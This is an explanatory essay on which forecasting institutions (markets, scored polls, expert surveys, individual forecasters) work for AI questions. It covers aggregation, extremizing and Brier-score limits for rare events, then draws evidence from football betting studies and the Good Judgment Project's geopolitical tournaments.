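# Which forecasting institutions work for AI questions when information is scarce and outcomes are hard to predict

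## How forecasts are made, combined and scored, and why rare events are hard to score

A forecasting institution turns people's judgments into a forecast. Examples include betting markets, panels of scored forecasters, surveys of experts, and single writers who publish their own predictions. People who plan for artificial intelligence can consult all of these, and they get different answers. In 2022 a forecasting tournament asked two groups how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 3% among AI specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters, who were picked for their accuracy in earlier tournaments, usually on short-run political questions. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, quote both figures and argue that neither is fit to guide a government.

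Nobody can wait until 2100 to see which group was closer, so anyone choosing between the two forecasts has to judge them by how each group reached its answer and how well its members have forecast other things. For an event this rare, a good record on other questions is weak evidence.

### Markets, polls, surveys and individuals

A prediction market trades contracts that pay a fixed sum, say $1, if an event happens. At a price of 20 cents, anyone who thinks the chance is 30% expects to profit by buying. Their buying pushes the price up, and observers can read the price as a probability. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) gives the standard rule for how much to stake. Someone who knows that a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and can bet on it at even odds, should stake 20% of their funds on each toss, while someone who knows only that it is a coin should stake nothing. So a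 well-informed trader with a lot of money moves the price much more than an equally well-informed trader with little.

A prediction poll involves no trading. People state probabilities directly and revise them when they like, and the organisers score them once the outcome is known. A formula combines the answers, often giving more weight to people with good records. A prediction poll differs from an opinion poll in that it asks people what they expect to happen. Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2015), in *Partial Information Framework*, give the example of a liberal voter in a conservative state, who may name one candidate when asked how they will vote and another when asked who will win.

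If a forecasting contest pays only the top scorer, it makes sense for forecasters to gamble on a few bold answers instead of reporting honest ones. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) quotes the winner of a 2022 contest, who tried to "deliberately structure my answers to maximize my probability of winning". MacKay advises making any reward proportional to the score.

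People who run surveys usually question respondents once, weight their answers equally and report the median. Often nobody scores the respondents afterward. But a survey can gather the views of hundreds or thousands of domain experts (people chosen for their knowledge of the subject, whatever their forecasting record) who would never open a trading account. An individual forecaster publishes a number or a dated scenario with the reasoning attached, and puts their reputation at risk. Readers decide how much weight that forecast deserves.

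### What averaging can and cannot repair

Markets, polls and surveys all combine many people's forecasts into one number, called an aggregate forecast. When people's errors are independent, averaging cancels out much of the error. Suppose the right answer is 30% and each of 100 people typically misses by ten points, some high and some low. Their average typically misses by about one point.

Now suppose the forecasters have all read the same misleading report, and each starts fifteen points too high. Their average will also be fifteen points too high, however many people are included. Narayanan and Kapoor raise this objection to pooled estimates of AI risk. People often go into AI research because they believe AI can change the world, and their colleagues then reinforce that belief. Superforecasters could share the opposite bias, because they earned their records largely on questions where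 dramatic change was unusual. Both groups may also share an error. After the tournament, its organisers, the Forecasting Research Institute, noted in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that people mostly treat tiny probabilities as zero but overweight them when asked about them.

Averaging can also produce a forecast that is too close to 50%. If two people start at 50% and each finds an independent piece of evidence that justifies moving to 70%, their average is 70%. Someone who had seen both pieces should be more confident. Each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3, so together they turn even odds into 49 to 9, or a probability of about 84%. If both people had read the same article instead, 70% would be right.

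Forecasters call the correction "extremizing": pushing an average towards 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity*, worked out when it helps, and found that the push should usually be larger the more the members' information differs and the more they know between them. The later paper by Satopää, Jensen and colleagues tried this approach on political forecasts, and on guesses by 416 students at the weights of 20 people in photographs. In both cases a model that put disagreement down to differing information beat the usual kinds of average. (The students all saw the same photographs, but they could still attend to different things in them.)

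For rare events, it is easy to push the combined forecast in the wrong direction. Satopää and his co-authors set the starting probability in their model at 50% for convenience, and say that it can be changed. Suppose it is 1%, and two people with separate evidence have each moved up to 3%. The same arithmetic now gives nearly 9%, so a mechanical push toward the nearer extreme, zero, would make the forecast worse. The correct push is away from the probability everybody started with, but there is no agreed starting probability for extinction by AI. Organisers normally set the size of the push using past questions with known answers, and extinction by AI has no such record.

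### Scarce information and low predictability

A forecast can fail because the forecaster lacked information, or because nothing a person could know had yet settled the outcome. The first problem is information scarcity, which means that there is too little data, that there are too few past cases or informed participants, or that these are expensive to obtain. For example, if a company has secretly decided to release a product in March, the people who made the decision can easily predict the release, but outsiders lack the information to do so. The second problem is low predictability. For example, nobody can forecast a lottery draw, even with full knowledge of how the lottery works.

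When information is scarce, an institution can help by finding the people who have it and giving them a reason to reveal it. But when outcomes are hard to predict, the best market and the most basic survey should both produce forecasts near the base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before, so money spent on more sophisticated forecasting is mostly wasted.

It is hard to tell whether forecasts are poor because the outcome is inherently unpredictable or because the forecasters lack information. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, studied this question using the spread of posts on Twitter, a subject with about as much data as any social scientist could hope for. Using only what was known before each post went out, their best model explained less than half of the variation in how far posts spread. In simulations,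 perfect prior knowledge allowed much better predictions, but small errors in that knowledge were enough to spoil them. They concluded that predictions probably couldn't get much better in practice. Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, are more hopeful about social prediction in general, because some outcomes that looked nearly random in conventional surveys have become more predictable with richer records, including essays that people wrote as children. If they are right, a poor result today is weak evidence of a permanent limit.

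AI questions probably differ a good deal in how predictable they are. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, a blog essay from Astral Codex Ten, observes that sports leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched and results unpredictable. It suggests that whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050 might be the opposite case, a question that someone who truly understood AI and economics could answer almost with certainty. That seems too strong, because the result will also depend on laws and elections that are not yet settled. But the essay is right that current disagreement about AI may come more from ignorance than from chance.

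### When experience makes people better

An outcome can be predictable in principle even if no one has learned to predict it. The psychologist Klein had spent years documenting the good snap judgments of fire commanders, and his colleague Kahneman had spent as long studying the bad ones of confident professionals. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to contain valid cues, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those cues through practice with good feedback.

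Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could identify infants who were developing dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, and researchers found that a few of the cues they used were the opposite of the signs in adults. Stock traders fail the first condition, because if public information predicted that a share would rise, its price would already reflect that. Kahneman and Klein think long-range political forecasting fails it too, and they call the task impossible. The experts whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock studied did no better at such forecasting than untrained newspaper readers.

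Their conditions are about intuition, but forecasts made by calculation need regularities just as much. Kahneman and Klein add that professionals can be expert in some parts of their work and not in others. Weather forecasters are better at predicting temperature than hail, and auditors are better at judging accounts receivable than at spotting signs of fraud. Similarly, a researcher who is excellent at judging which training method will work may have no special ability to predict how fast hospitals will adopt the result. The researcher's confidence won't show where their expertise ends, because people feel sure of a judgment when their evidence is consistent, even if that evidence is poor.

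### Five kinds of AI question

AI questions range from those that nearly meet both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions to those that meet neither. Five kinds of question recur in the cases that follow.

| Kind of question | Example | When the answer comes | Past cases to learn from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next year's value of a tracked measure | The best score on a given test next December | Within about a year | A run of earlier values |
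| Adoption and revenue | An AI company's sales next year | Within a year or two | Company accounts, earlier technologies |
| A named capability milestone | A medal-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by a set date | By the set date | Other milestones, few of them alike |
| The date of AGI | The year in which AI can do nearly all intellectual work | Perhaps after decades, perhaps disputed | None |
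| Catastrophe | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | Too late to be of use | None |

For the first two kinds, forecasters learn every year how wrong they were, and they can always fall back on trend extrapolation, which extends the recent rate of change. Milestones are harder because each happens only once, but they can be resolved cleanly, using criteria fixed in advance. Paleka and colleagues mention a market on whether AI would win at least bronze at the Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, where people had been betting and explaining their reasons since May 2023. For artificial general intelligence (AGI), even the resolution is in doubt, because people who use the term disagree about what would count. Catastrophe has no past cases, and most forecasters give it a low probability, which creates a separate difficulty.

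### The Brier score

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score: the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, averaged over all the questions. Lower is better. For a forecast of 80%:

- the event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- the event does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

A forecaster who always answers 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. Published scores need checking, because several versions of the formula are in use. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024), for instance, reports scores on a scale from 0 to 2. On a yes-or-no question, that version adds the squared gaps between forecast and outcome for both "yes" and "no", so its scores are exactly twice those on the 0-to-1 scale.

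The score is popular for two reasons. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. Also, as MacKay shows, the average of a group's forecasts always scores at least as well as its members do on average. If one person says 20% and another 40%, and the event happens, they score 0.64 and 0.36, a mean of 0.50. Their average forecast of 30% scores 0.49. This guarantee only compares the average forecast with the members' mean score, and averaging doesn't correct an error they all share.

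Another common check is calibration, whether events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. It can mislead badly on rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals. One forecaster gives every cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope and is perfectly calibrated, since one in a hundred does. A second gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and about half a percent to each of the rest. The second forecaster is more useful but looks worse calibrated. The Brier score, where lower is better, does put the second forecaster ahead, but only by 0.0085 against 0.0099, because even real skill changes the score very little when events are rare.

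### How many questions it takes

Suppose two forecasters answer the same N independent questions, and each event has the same true probability p. One forecaster always says p and the other always says q. The formula for the smallest difference between them that can be distinguished from luck follows from MacKay's expressions for the gap between two forecasters' scores.

1. Write X for the outcome, 1 or 0. On one question the rival's score exceeds the truthful forecaster's by (q − X)² − (p − X)², which multiplies out to (q − p)(q + p − 2X).
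2. On average X equals p. Putting p in its place gives (q − p)(q − p), or (p − q)². This is the truthful forecaster's expected lead per question.
3. Luck enters only through X, whose standard deviation is √(p(1−p)). The expression in step 1 multiplies X by 2(q − p), so the lead on a single question has a standard deviation of 2|p − q|√(p(1−p)).
4. Averaging over N independent questions divides that by √N. The result is the standard error, the typical size of the luck left in the average.
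5. Ask for an expected lead of two standard errors: (p − q)² = 4|p − q|√(p(1−p)) / √N. Divide both sides by |p − q|, solve for √N and square it:

N = 16p(1−p) / (p − q)²

If the true probability is 50% and a rival says 60%, the formula gives 400 questions. MacKay reaches the same number, and adds that the worse forecaster would still score better about 2% of the time, and 16% of the time after only 100 questions. MacKay won a 2010 World Cup prediction contest at the University of York by 0.002 over 64 matches, and attributes the win to luck.

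If the true probability is 3% and the rival says 1%, the number of questions needed is 16 × 0.03 × 0.97 / 0.02², or about 1,160. The forecaster who says 3% has an expected lead of only 0.0004 per question. Over the full set, that forecaster expects about 35 events and the rival about 12, so the comparison depends on a difference of about two dozen events. If both probabilities are ten times smaller, 0.3% and 0.1%, the number of questions needed rises to about 12,000. Separating the two medians of 2022 would take nearly 700 independent questions if the specialists' 3% were the true figure, each with the same chance of an outcome like human extinction.

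If the true rate is instead 0.38%, the formula gives only about 90 questions. That figure is unreliable because the formula assumes enough events for luck to even out, and 90 questions at 0.38% would most likely contain no event at all. In that case, someone who had answered "zero" throughout would beat both groups. The Brier score penalises such forecasts only lightly in any case. *The problem with the Brier score* compares forecasts of 0% and 25% for an event with a true chance of 10%. The forecast of 0% gets the better expected score, although a planner who relied on it would take no precautions.

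The main alternative, the logarithmic score, uses the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It gives an infinite penalty to anyone who called an event impossible when it then occurred, which removes the leniency towards forecasts of zero. It helps much less with the shortage of questions, because distinguishing 3% from 1% at two standard errors still takes about 840 questions.

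Earthquake forecasters also have to score forecasts of rare events, and they do it by gathering more cases. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) runs simulations with a true probability of one in a thousand and between 2,000 and 20,000 bins, each of which can have its own earthquake. The paper recommends checking, before looking at the outcomes, whether the expected amount of data is enough to distinguish the competing forecasts. A tournament of 50 questions is enough to distinguish forecasts of 50% from forecasts of 80%. Gathering more cases doesn't work for human extinction, which can't be split into separate events.

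### Can a record on ordinary questions stand in?

A group's average score on a mix of resolved questions is weak evidence of its skill at forecasting rare events. Paleka and colleagues give an example with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% chance, where lower scores are better. A forecaster who gets every rare event exactly right but knows nothing about the coin flips averages about 0.125. A forecaster who knows nothing about the rare events beyond their 5% chance, but has enough skill on the coin flips to cut the score there from 0.25 to 0.15, gets a better average of about 0.10.

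Narayanan and Kapoor extend the point with a thought experiment. Two forecasters know the true probability of everything they are asked about, but one of them never goes below 1%, and so would report a one-in-a-million risk as one in a hundred. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, if true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, each forecaster would need to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts for the better one to have a 95% chance of scoring better under the logarithmic score, and a trillion under the Brier score. Those totals assume that the two answer different sets of questions, so one may simply draw an easier set. If they answer the same questions, the five-step method above reduces the Brier figure to roughly a hundred thousand, which is still far more questions than any forecaster has time for.

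Hickman (2024), who was working at the forecasting platform Metaculus at the time, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that putting probabilities on rare or unique events is still useful and can help with policy. The arithmetic of scoring rare events doesn't rule that out. A forecaster who says 3% has made a definite claim, and critics can ask which steps in the reasoning produced the number and what evidence would change it. But the forecaster's Brier score on elections can't settle whether the 3% is right.

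## Football betting: bookmakers, exchanges and tipsters compared across five leagues

Football forecasts are unusually easy to score because every match ends in a home win, a draw or an away win within about two hours of kick-off, and there are thousands of matches each season. English football is also split into ranked divisions, and the public knows far more about teams in the top divisions than about those lower down. *Information and Predictability* (Reade, 2014) uses these divisions to study how forecasts change when information is scarcer and results are harder to predict.

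Reade collected forecasts from OddsPortal, a website that compares betting odds, for 7,622 matches played in the top five English divisions between 2011 and 2014. The forecasts came from 58 bookmakers, which set their own odds and take the other side of every bet, and from three betting exchanges, Betfair, Betdaq and Matchbook. The exchanges are prediction markets, where customers bet against one another and pay a commission. Reade also used the picks of tipsters, OddsPortal users who post predictions without having to bet on them.

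Odds convert into probabilities. If a £1 bet returns £4 when it wins, the implied chance is one in four. The implied chances for the three results usually add up to more than 100% because the odds include a profit margin, and Reade corrected for that. For the tipsters, Reade used the share who picked each result as its probability.

### Results by division

Reade expected the best forecasts in the Premier League, the top division. Journalists cover it closely, so news of an injury or a tired squad spreads quickly. People searched Google for it about seven times as often as for the next three divisions combined, and more than a hundred times as often as for the fifth. Its results should also be easier to predict because its teams are less equal. The best teams in a lower division get promoted, while the best Premier League teams stay and keep beating weaker opponents.

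In the table, the hit rate is how often a match ended in the result that the source rated most likely. The last column gives the tipsters' squared error (the Brier score) minus the exchanges', for home wins only.

| Division | Exchanges' hit rate | Bookmakers' hit rate | Tipsters' hit rate | Tipsters' extra squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premier League | 55.9% | 55.3% | 52.7% | 0.036 |
| Second tier | 45.4% | 45.3% | 43.5% | 0.063 |
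| Third tier | 46.9% | 46.8% | 43.6% | 0.074 |
| Fourth tier | 44.3% | 43.9% | 40.2% | 0.077 |
| Fifth tier | 49.1% | 49.2% | 46.2% | 0.088 |

Exchanges and bookmakers were about equally accurate in every league, and both beat the tipsters. Spann and Skiera (2009), in *Sports forecasting*, found the same ranking in Germany's top division. However, Franck, Verbeek and Nüesch (2010), in *Prediction accuracy of different market structures*, found an exchange more accurate than bookmakers over 5,478 matches in Europe's five biggest leagues.

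The tipsters might have done better in the fourth tier by picking the home team every time. *Information, prices and efficiency in an online betting market* (Elaad, Reade and Singleton, 2020) covers 16,407 matches in the top four divisions between 2010 and 2018, and home teams won 43.2% of the fourth-tier matches.

All three groups did better in the fifth tier than in the second, third or fourth, even though it had the least public information. The exchanges' hit rate was nearly five points higher than in the fourth tier, which is unlikely to be luck with about 1,600 matches in each division. Reade suggests that the fifth tier is easier to predict because it mixes professional and semi-professional clubs. That's plausible, but Reade didn't check whether the extra hits came from matches between the two kinds of club. If they did, the difference in strength between the clubs helped forecasters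 more than the lack of information hurt them.

The Premier League has both more information and less evenly matched teams, so we can't tell from its better forecasts which of the two matters more. Figures from Elaad and colleagues help a little. The average amount bet per match on the exchanges fell from about £23,000 in the Premier League to £3,000 in the second tier and under £900 in the fourth. The bookmakers' squared error, averaged over the three possible results, rose from 0.190 in the Premier League to 0.208 in the second tier, but only to 0.212 in the fourth. The bookmakers were therefore almost as accurate in the fourth tier as in the second, although less than a third as much money was bet per match on the exchanges.

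All these errors are also close to those of someone who knew nothing about the teams. Knowing only how often home wins, draws and away wins occur in each division, that person would have scored about 0.215 in the Premier League and 0.217 in the fourth tier. The bookmakers were dozens of competing companies with years of data and their own money at risk, and their odds improved on those scores by roughly 11% in the Premier League and 2% in the fourth tier.

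### Did scarce information hurt the tipsters most?

The table's last column seems to show that it did, because the tipsters' extra error on home wins more than doubles between the Premier League and the fifth tier. But part of that error arises because the tipsters didn't state probabilities, so Reade had to use the share of them who picked each result instead.

Suppose 100 tipsters all correctly believe that the home team has a 55% chance of winning. Each can pick only one result, so all 100 pick a home win and the recorded forecast is 100%. Although their beliefs are accurate, this forecast has an expected squared error of 0.45, compared with about 0.25 for a forecast of 55%.

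Small crowds make this worse. If tipsters overall are evenly split on whether the home team will win, but only a few tip a given match, the share who pick the home team will vary by chance. That adds about 0.025 to the expected squared error with ten tipsters and 0.05 with five, but less than 0.001 with 300. The tipsters' extra error was 0.052 larger in the fifth tier than in the top tier, so small crowds could account for much of the difference. Reade notes that the most popular matches in both divisions drew more than 300 tips and some others fewer than ten, but doesn't give a typical number for either division.

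Reade also compared average absolute errors, which leave out the squaring, and the tipsters came out slightly ahead of the bookmakers and exchanges on nearly every kind of bet. This result is no more trustworthy, because absolute error rewards exaggeration. In the example above, the recorded forecast of 100% has a lower expected absolute error (0.45) than the correct forecast of 55% (0.495).

Hit rates are less affected by this problem because they depend only on which result was the most popular pick. The tipsters' hit rate was lower than the exchanges' by 3.2 percentage points in the Premier League, 4.1 in the fourth tier and 2.8 in the fifth. The tipsters did worse throughout, but there is little sign that the gap widened as information became scarcer.

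### What tips can add to prices

A forecaster who does worse than the market may still know something that the market has missed. Brown and Reade (2018), in *The Wisdom of Amateur Crowds*, went back to OddsPortal to look for such knowledge. The website ranks tipsters by the return their tips would have earned, so tipsters have a reason to look for odds that are too generous, not just for likely winners. Brown and Reade collected 1.79 million tips on many sports, made between 2012 and 2017 by a random sample of 4,995 tipsters.

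Among bets with the same odds, those that a majority of tipsters backed won about 1.6 percentage points more often than the rest. Betting on all the events in the sample at average bookmaker odds would have lost 2.3% of the money staked. Betting only when there was more than one tip and a majority agreed would have made 1.3% on average, over 68,339 bets. Over that many bets, luck would typically shift the average return by only about 0.4 percentage points, so the profit is unlikely to be due to chance.

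The value seems to have come from pooling tips. When Brown and Reade included events with a single tip, the return fell to almost zero. Following only the tipsters with better past returns made 1.1%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the whole crowd's return. Tipsters can see earlier tips, so some may have copied others. Brown and Reade think a system that hid earlier tips might do better.

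The 2014 study used odds from just before kick-off, whereas the later data record the odds on display when people posted their tips. The tipsters may therefore have reacted faster than the bookmakers to news that the odds reflected by the start of the match. Even so, their picks were worth adding to the price at the time. Brown and Reade point to a similar result in Spann and Skiera's German data, where forecasts from the betting market alone were right 53.7% of the time and forecasts combining the market with tips were right 56.5% of the time. A planner who already has a market price should therefore ask what another source would add to it, rather than whether that source beats the market on its own.

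### The favourite-longshot bias

Prices can also be systematically wrong. Suppose events priced at 5 cents happen 3% of the time and events priced at 95 cents happen 97% of the time. Buyers at 5 cents lose 40% of their money on average, and buyers at 95 cents gain about 2%. Economists call this pattern the favourite-longshot bias. Where it exists, anyone who reads a low price as a probability will overestimate the risk of an unlikely event.

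Hurley and McDonough (1995) proposed one explanation, the cost of information. Bookmakers can afford to study the teams, but most customers can't. Customers who knew nothing would bet on favourites and outsiders equally, so bookmakers offer better odds on favourites and worse odds on outsiders to steer them towards the favourites. If this is right, the bias should be larger where information is harder to get. Vaughan Williams and Paton found that it was larger in lower-grade British horse races (*Why Is There a Favourite-Longshot Bias in British Racetrack Betting Markets?*, 1997), but they attributed at least some of the bias to a different information problem: bookmakers need protection against bettors who may know more than they do.

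Football gives this explanation less support. Reade found the bias in bookmakers' odds in the first, third and fifth tiers, but a slight bias the other way in the second and fourth. These results may be partly due to chance, because Reade's statistical tests treated about 56 forecasts of each match as separate evidence, although they all depended on one result. Elaad and colleagues allowed for this and found no significant bias in any of the top four divisions.

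Hegarty and Whelan (2025), in *Forecasting soccer matches with betting odds*, found a strong bias in the ordinary odds for a large sample of European matches, but efficient forecasts of the same matches from Asian handicap betting, in which the weaker team starts with an imaginary lead in goals. Information about a match is equally hard to get whichever bet a person makes, so the difficulty of getting it can't fully explain the bias. Whelan (2024), in *Risk Aversion and Favourite-Longshot Bias in a Competitive Fixed-Odds Betting Market*, shows that the bias can arise even if bettors are right on average, because bookmakers who dislike risk offer worse odds on outsiders.

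That can't explain a bias on exchanges, where there is no bookmaker. In *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) analysed 588 million trades on the exchange Polymarket. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar, and purchases at 90 cents or more gained 0.83 cents. The loss depends heavily on a few events that attracted a lot of money. When they weighted each event equally, it became a gain of 4.1 cents. They found the bias in politics and cryptocurrency but not in sport.

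Calibration also varies over a contract's life. Sports prices on Kalshi, a large American exchange, matched real frequencies well in the middle but poorly near the end, according to *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026). With so much variation, nobody can apply a standard correction from football to a 5-cent contract about AI.

### When information gets cheap enough to buy

Making information cheaper should improve forecasts, but perhaps more for some institutions than for others. *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (Galanis and Mikhalishchev, 2026) compares a market with a poll in a mathematical model. In the market, traders take turns announcing what a contract is worth. They can buy extra evidence before each turn, and they earn money by moving the announced value closer to the truth. In the poll, people can also buy evidence, but they all answer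 once, at the same time, and the organiser averages their answers.

One of their examples has a contract that will pay 0, 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. Call the two traders Anna and Ben. Anna knows only whether the payment is even or odd. Ben knows only whether it is an extreme value (0 or 3) or a middle one (1 or 2). Between them they know the answer, but neither can see it:

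- If the payment is even, Anna gives 0 a chance of 1/4 and 2 a chance of 3/4, so her estimate is 1.5.
- If it is odd, she gives 1 a chance of 3/4 and 3 a chance of 1/4, so her estimate is again 1.5.
- Ben is choosing between 0 and 3, or between 1 and 2, with equal chances. His estimate is 1.5 either way.

Anna and Ben both announce 1.5 whatever the payment is, so neither learns anything from the other. Ben has more to gain from evidence when the payment is 0 or 3, because 1.5 is then far from the truth. Once the cost of evidence falls below a certain point, he buys it in that case and announces something other than 1.5. Anna can then tell that the payment is 0 or 3, and because she knows whether it is even or odd, she can name it exactly. If Ben still announces 1.5, she can tell that the payment is 1 or 2 and again name it. The market therefore becomes perfectly accurate as soon as Ben starts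 buying evidence. In the poll, nobody hears anyone else's answer, so accuracy rises only gradually as each person buys more evidence.

Galanis and Mikhalishchev make strong assumptions to get this result. Their traders start from the same probabilities, reason perfectly, are indifferent to risk, see every announcement and can go on trading forever. Most importantly, the traders' combined knowledge is enough to determine the answer. That might be true for a company's secret release date, but not for the result of a football match before it starts. The poll in the model is also cruder than a good prediction poll, where people can revise their forecasts and may see those of others.

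The jump isn't guaranteed for ordinary yes-or-no contracts either. If several possible situations would make the answer "yes" and several others would make it "no", as with most contracts on AI, the market can get stuck at a wrong price even when evidence is very cheap. For example, when everyone already agrees on 99%, further evidence may be worth less than it costs. Reade's football figures don't show a jump. The exchanges' lead in hit rate was about the same in the Premier League, where information is cheapest, as in the fifth tier.

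### What AI questions lack

Football has thousands of similar matches, so bookmakers can look up how often a team of a given strength wins at home and find out within a season if their estimates are off. The Covid-19 pandemic tested how well this works when conditions change, because teams played in empty stadiums and home advantage shrank. *Betting Market Efficiency in the Presence of Unfamiliar Shocks* (2020) reports that the odds adapted slowly or not at all. *The Wisdom of No Crowds* (Whelan and Hegarty, 2023) used handicap betting in four top leagues and found that the odds quickly reflected a large drop in home advantage. Because researchers disagree about how well bettors handled one change to a familiar game, football offers little assurance about forecasts of AGI, which has no past cases.

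Quick results also separate good forecasters from bad ones. A bettor with poor judgement keeps losing money and eventually stops or bets less. Someone who predicts that AGI will arrive in 2050 might not find out for decades that they were wrong.

The money staked in a market gives people a reason to look for errors in its price, but there can be too little of it even on questions with a clear answer. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) finds that Kalshi's prices were more accurate than every poll-based model in state and Senate races, but that its markets on individual House seats, which ran for six days and attracted little money, did worse. A contract that pays out in 2050 would tie up a trader's money for decades. Nobody could collect on a bet that AI would cause human extinction, so traders who thought the risk was high would have no financial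 reason to push the price up.

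## Geopolitical tournaments: markets, scored polls and intelligence analysts

Forecasting politics is closer to forecasting AI than betting on football is, because each coup, treaty or election differs from the last and forecasters don't have thousands of near-identical cases to learn from. But many political questions have clear answers within months, so researchers have been able to score experts, markets and prediction polls on the same questions.

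### Tetlock's political experts

Tetlock began collecting forecasts in the 1980s and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The book covers about 82,000 probability estimates from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. On a typical question, they estimated how likely a quantity, such as a government's defence spending, was to rise, fall or stay about the same.

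This format let Tetlock compare the experts with rules that need no knowledge of politics. One rule gave each possibility a one-in-three chance, while others used base rates or assumed that the latest trend would continue. The average expert was about as accurate as the one-in-three rule and less accurate than simple trend extrapolation. In *Superforecasting* (2015), written with Dan Gardner, Tetlock reported that the experts' accuracy also fell the further ahead they forecast, declining towards chance by about five years out.

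The "dilettantes" who matched the experts in this study were mostly experts too, with doctorates, answering questions outside their own specialty. Undergraduates did far worse than either group. Gavin Leech found this when he went back to the book while working on Leech and Yagudin (2022), *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review for the research consultancy Arb. The study therefore suggests that specialising in a country adds little to a good general knowledge of politics, but not that knowledge is useless. People often retell it as a victory of ordinary newspaper readers over experts, which is also how Kahneman and Klein describe it.

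### How the Good Judgment Project found its superforecasters

From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, ran a tournament to find better ways of forecasting world events. IARPA selected five university and industry groups to take part, according to Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions*. Typical questions were whether China would seize a disputed shoal before 1 January 2014 and whether work would begin on a certain pipeline by a given date. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won the tournament.

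*Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes how the project found its best forecasters. It recruited people with at least a bachelor's degree through professional societies, alumni associations and word of mouth. Volunteers completed about two hours of tests and an hour of training, and those who forecast at least 25 questions in a season received a gift certificate. The four seasons lasted about nine months each and had 482 resolved questions in total. At the end of a season, the project invited the top 2% of each experimental group to become superforecasters, and most of them then worked in teams with one another.

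Choosing the top 2% of thousands of people will always include some who were merely lucky. If luck explained everything, one season's ranking would not predict the next. Among ordinary forecasters who stayed in a prediction poll, the correlation between rankings in consecutive seasons was 0.38, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Among market traders it was 0.20, perhaps because one large bet can largely determine a trader's results for the season. But when the project moved its highest-earning traders into the superforecasters' polls, they did as well as people who had qualified through polls.

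### Markets against polls

The project also ran a large experiment, which Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues (2017) reported in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*. The researchers randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to a prediction market, a poll they answered alone, or a poll they answered in teams. Superforecasters did not take part. Over two seasons and 261 events, the market price was more accurate than the plain average of the poll forecasts. But the team polls beat the market when the researchers combined the team forecasts using a formula that favoured recent answers and good forecasters. In Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov put the reduction in error at 10–20%. The polls' lead was largest in the early stages of long-running questions.

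A different formula could reverse the result, and *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) gives scores step by step that show which parts of the formula mattered. The study used 535 volunteers whom the project had randomly assigned to a market. Traders had to state the probability of the event before placing any order, so the researchers obtained a price and a poll from the same people at the same moments. The scores below cover 113 yes-or-no questions and use the version of the Brier scale that runs from 0 to 2, on which someone who always answered 50% would score 0.5.

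| Forecast | Brier score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Market price | 0.227 |
| Plain average of stated probabilities | 0.283 |
| Average of the most recent 20% only | 0.249 |
| The same, weighted by past accuracy | 0.217 |
| The same, then extremized | 0.210 |
| Midpoint between that forecast and the market price | 0.210 |

The plain average does much worse, largely because it includes stale answers. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and the plain average gave a forecast from the first week as much weight as one from the day before. A market avoids this problem because its price is the latest trade. Dropping old answers achieved almost half of the formula's total reduction in error.

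Weighting by past accuracy removed nearly as much. The researchers gave each person a weight between 0.1 and 1 based on earlier scores, then raised it to the fourth power, so someone with a weight of 0.5 had a sixteenth of the influence of someone with a weight of 1.

Extremizing added little. The formula replaced a combined probability p with p²/(p² + (1−p)²), which turns 70% into about 84%.

The finished poll scored better than the market, but with only 113 questions the difference could easily be luck (p = 0.15). The evidence for combining the two is stronger. The midpoint between price and poll had the same average score as the poll, but its lead over the price varied much less between questions (p = 0.004), and it beat the price on 85% of them. The traders' stated beliefs still contained information that their trades had not put into the price, even though in theory traders should keep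 trading until the price reflects what they believe.

### Thin trading and the design of the market

The market in the 2017 experiment was a continuous double auction, in which people trade only with one another. Anyone who wants to buy at 40 cents has to wait for someone willing to sell at that price. On an obscure question there may be no such seller, so the price can stay the same even as news comes out.

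The economist Robin Hanson proposed a remedy called the logarithmic market scoring rule. A computer program, the market maker, always offers to trade. If traders hold y "yes" shares and n "no" shares, each paying $100 if correct, the program sets the price of the next "yes" share at

100 × e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

The organisers choose b, which controls how far each purchase moves the price. The Good Judgment Project set b at 250. At the start, y and n are both zero and the price is $50. A trader can then buy 100 "yes" shares without finding a seller, paying about $55 each and pushing the price to $59.87.

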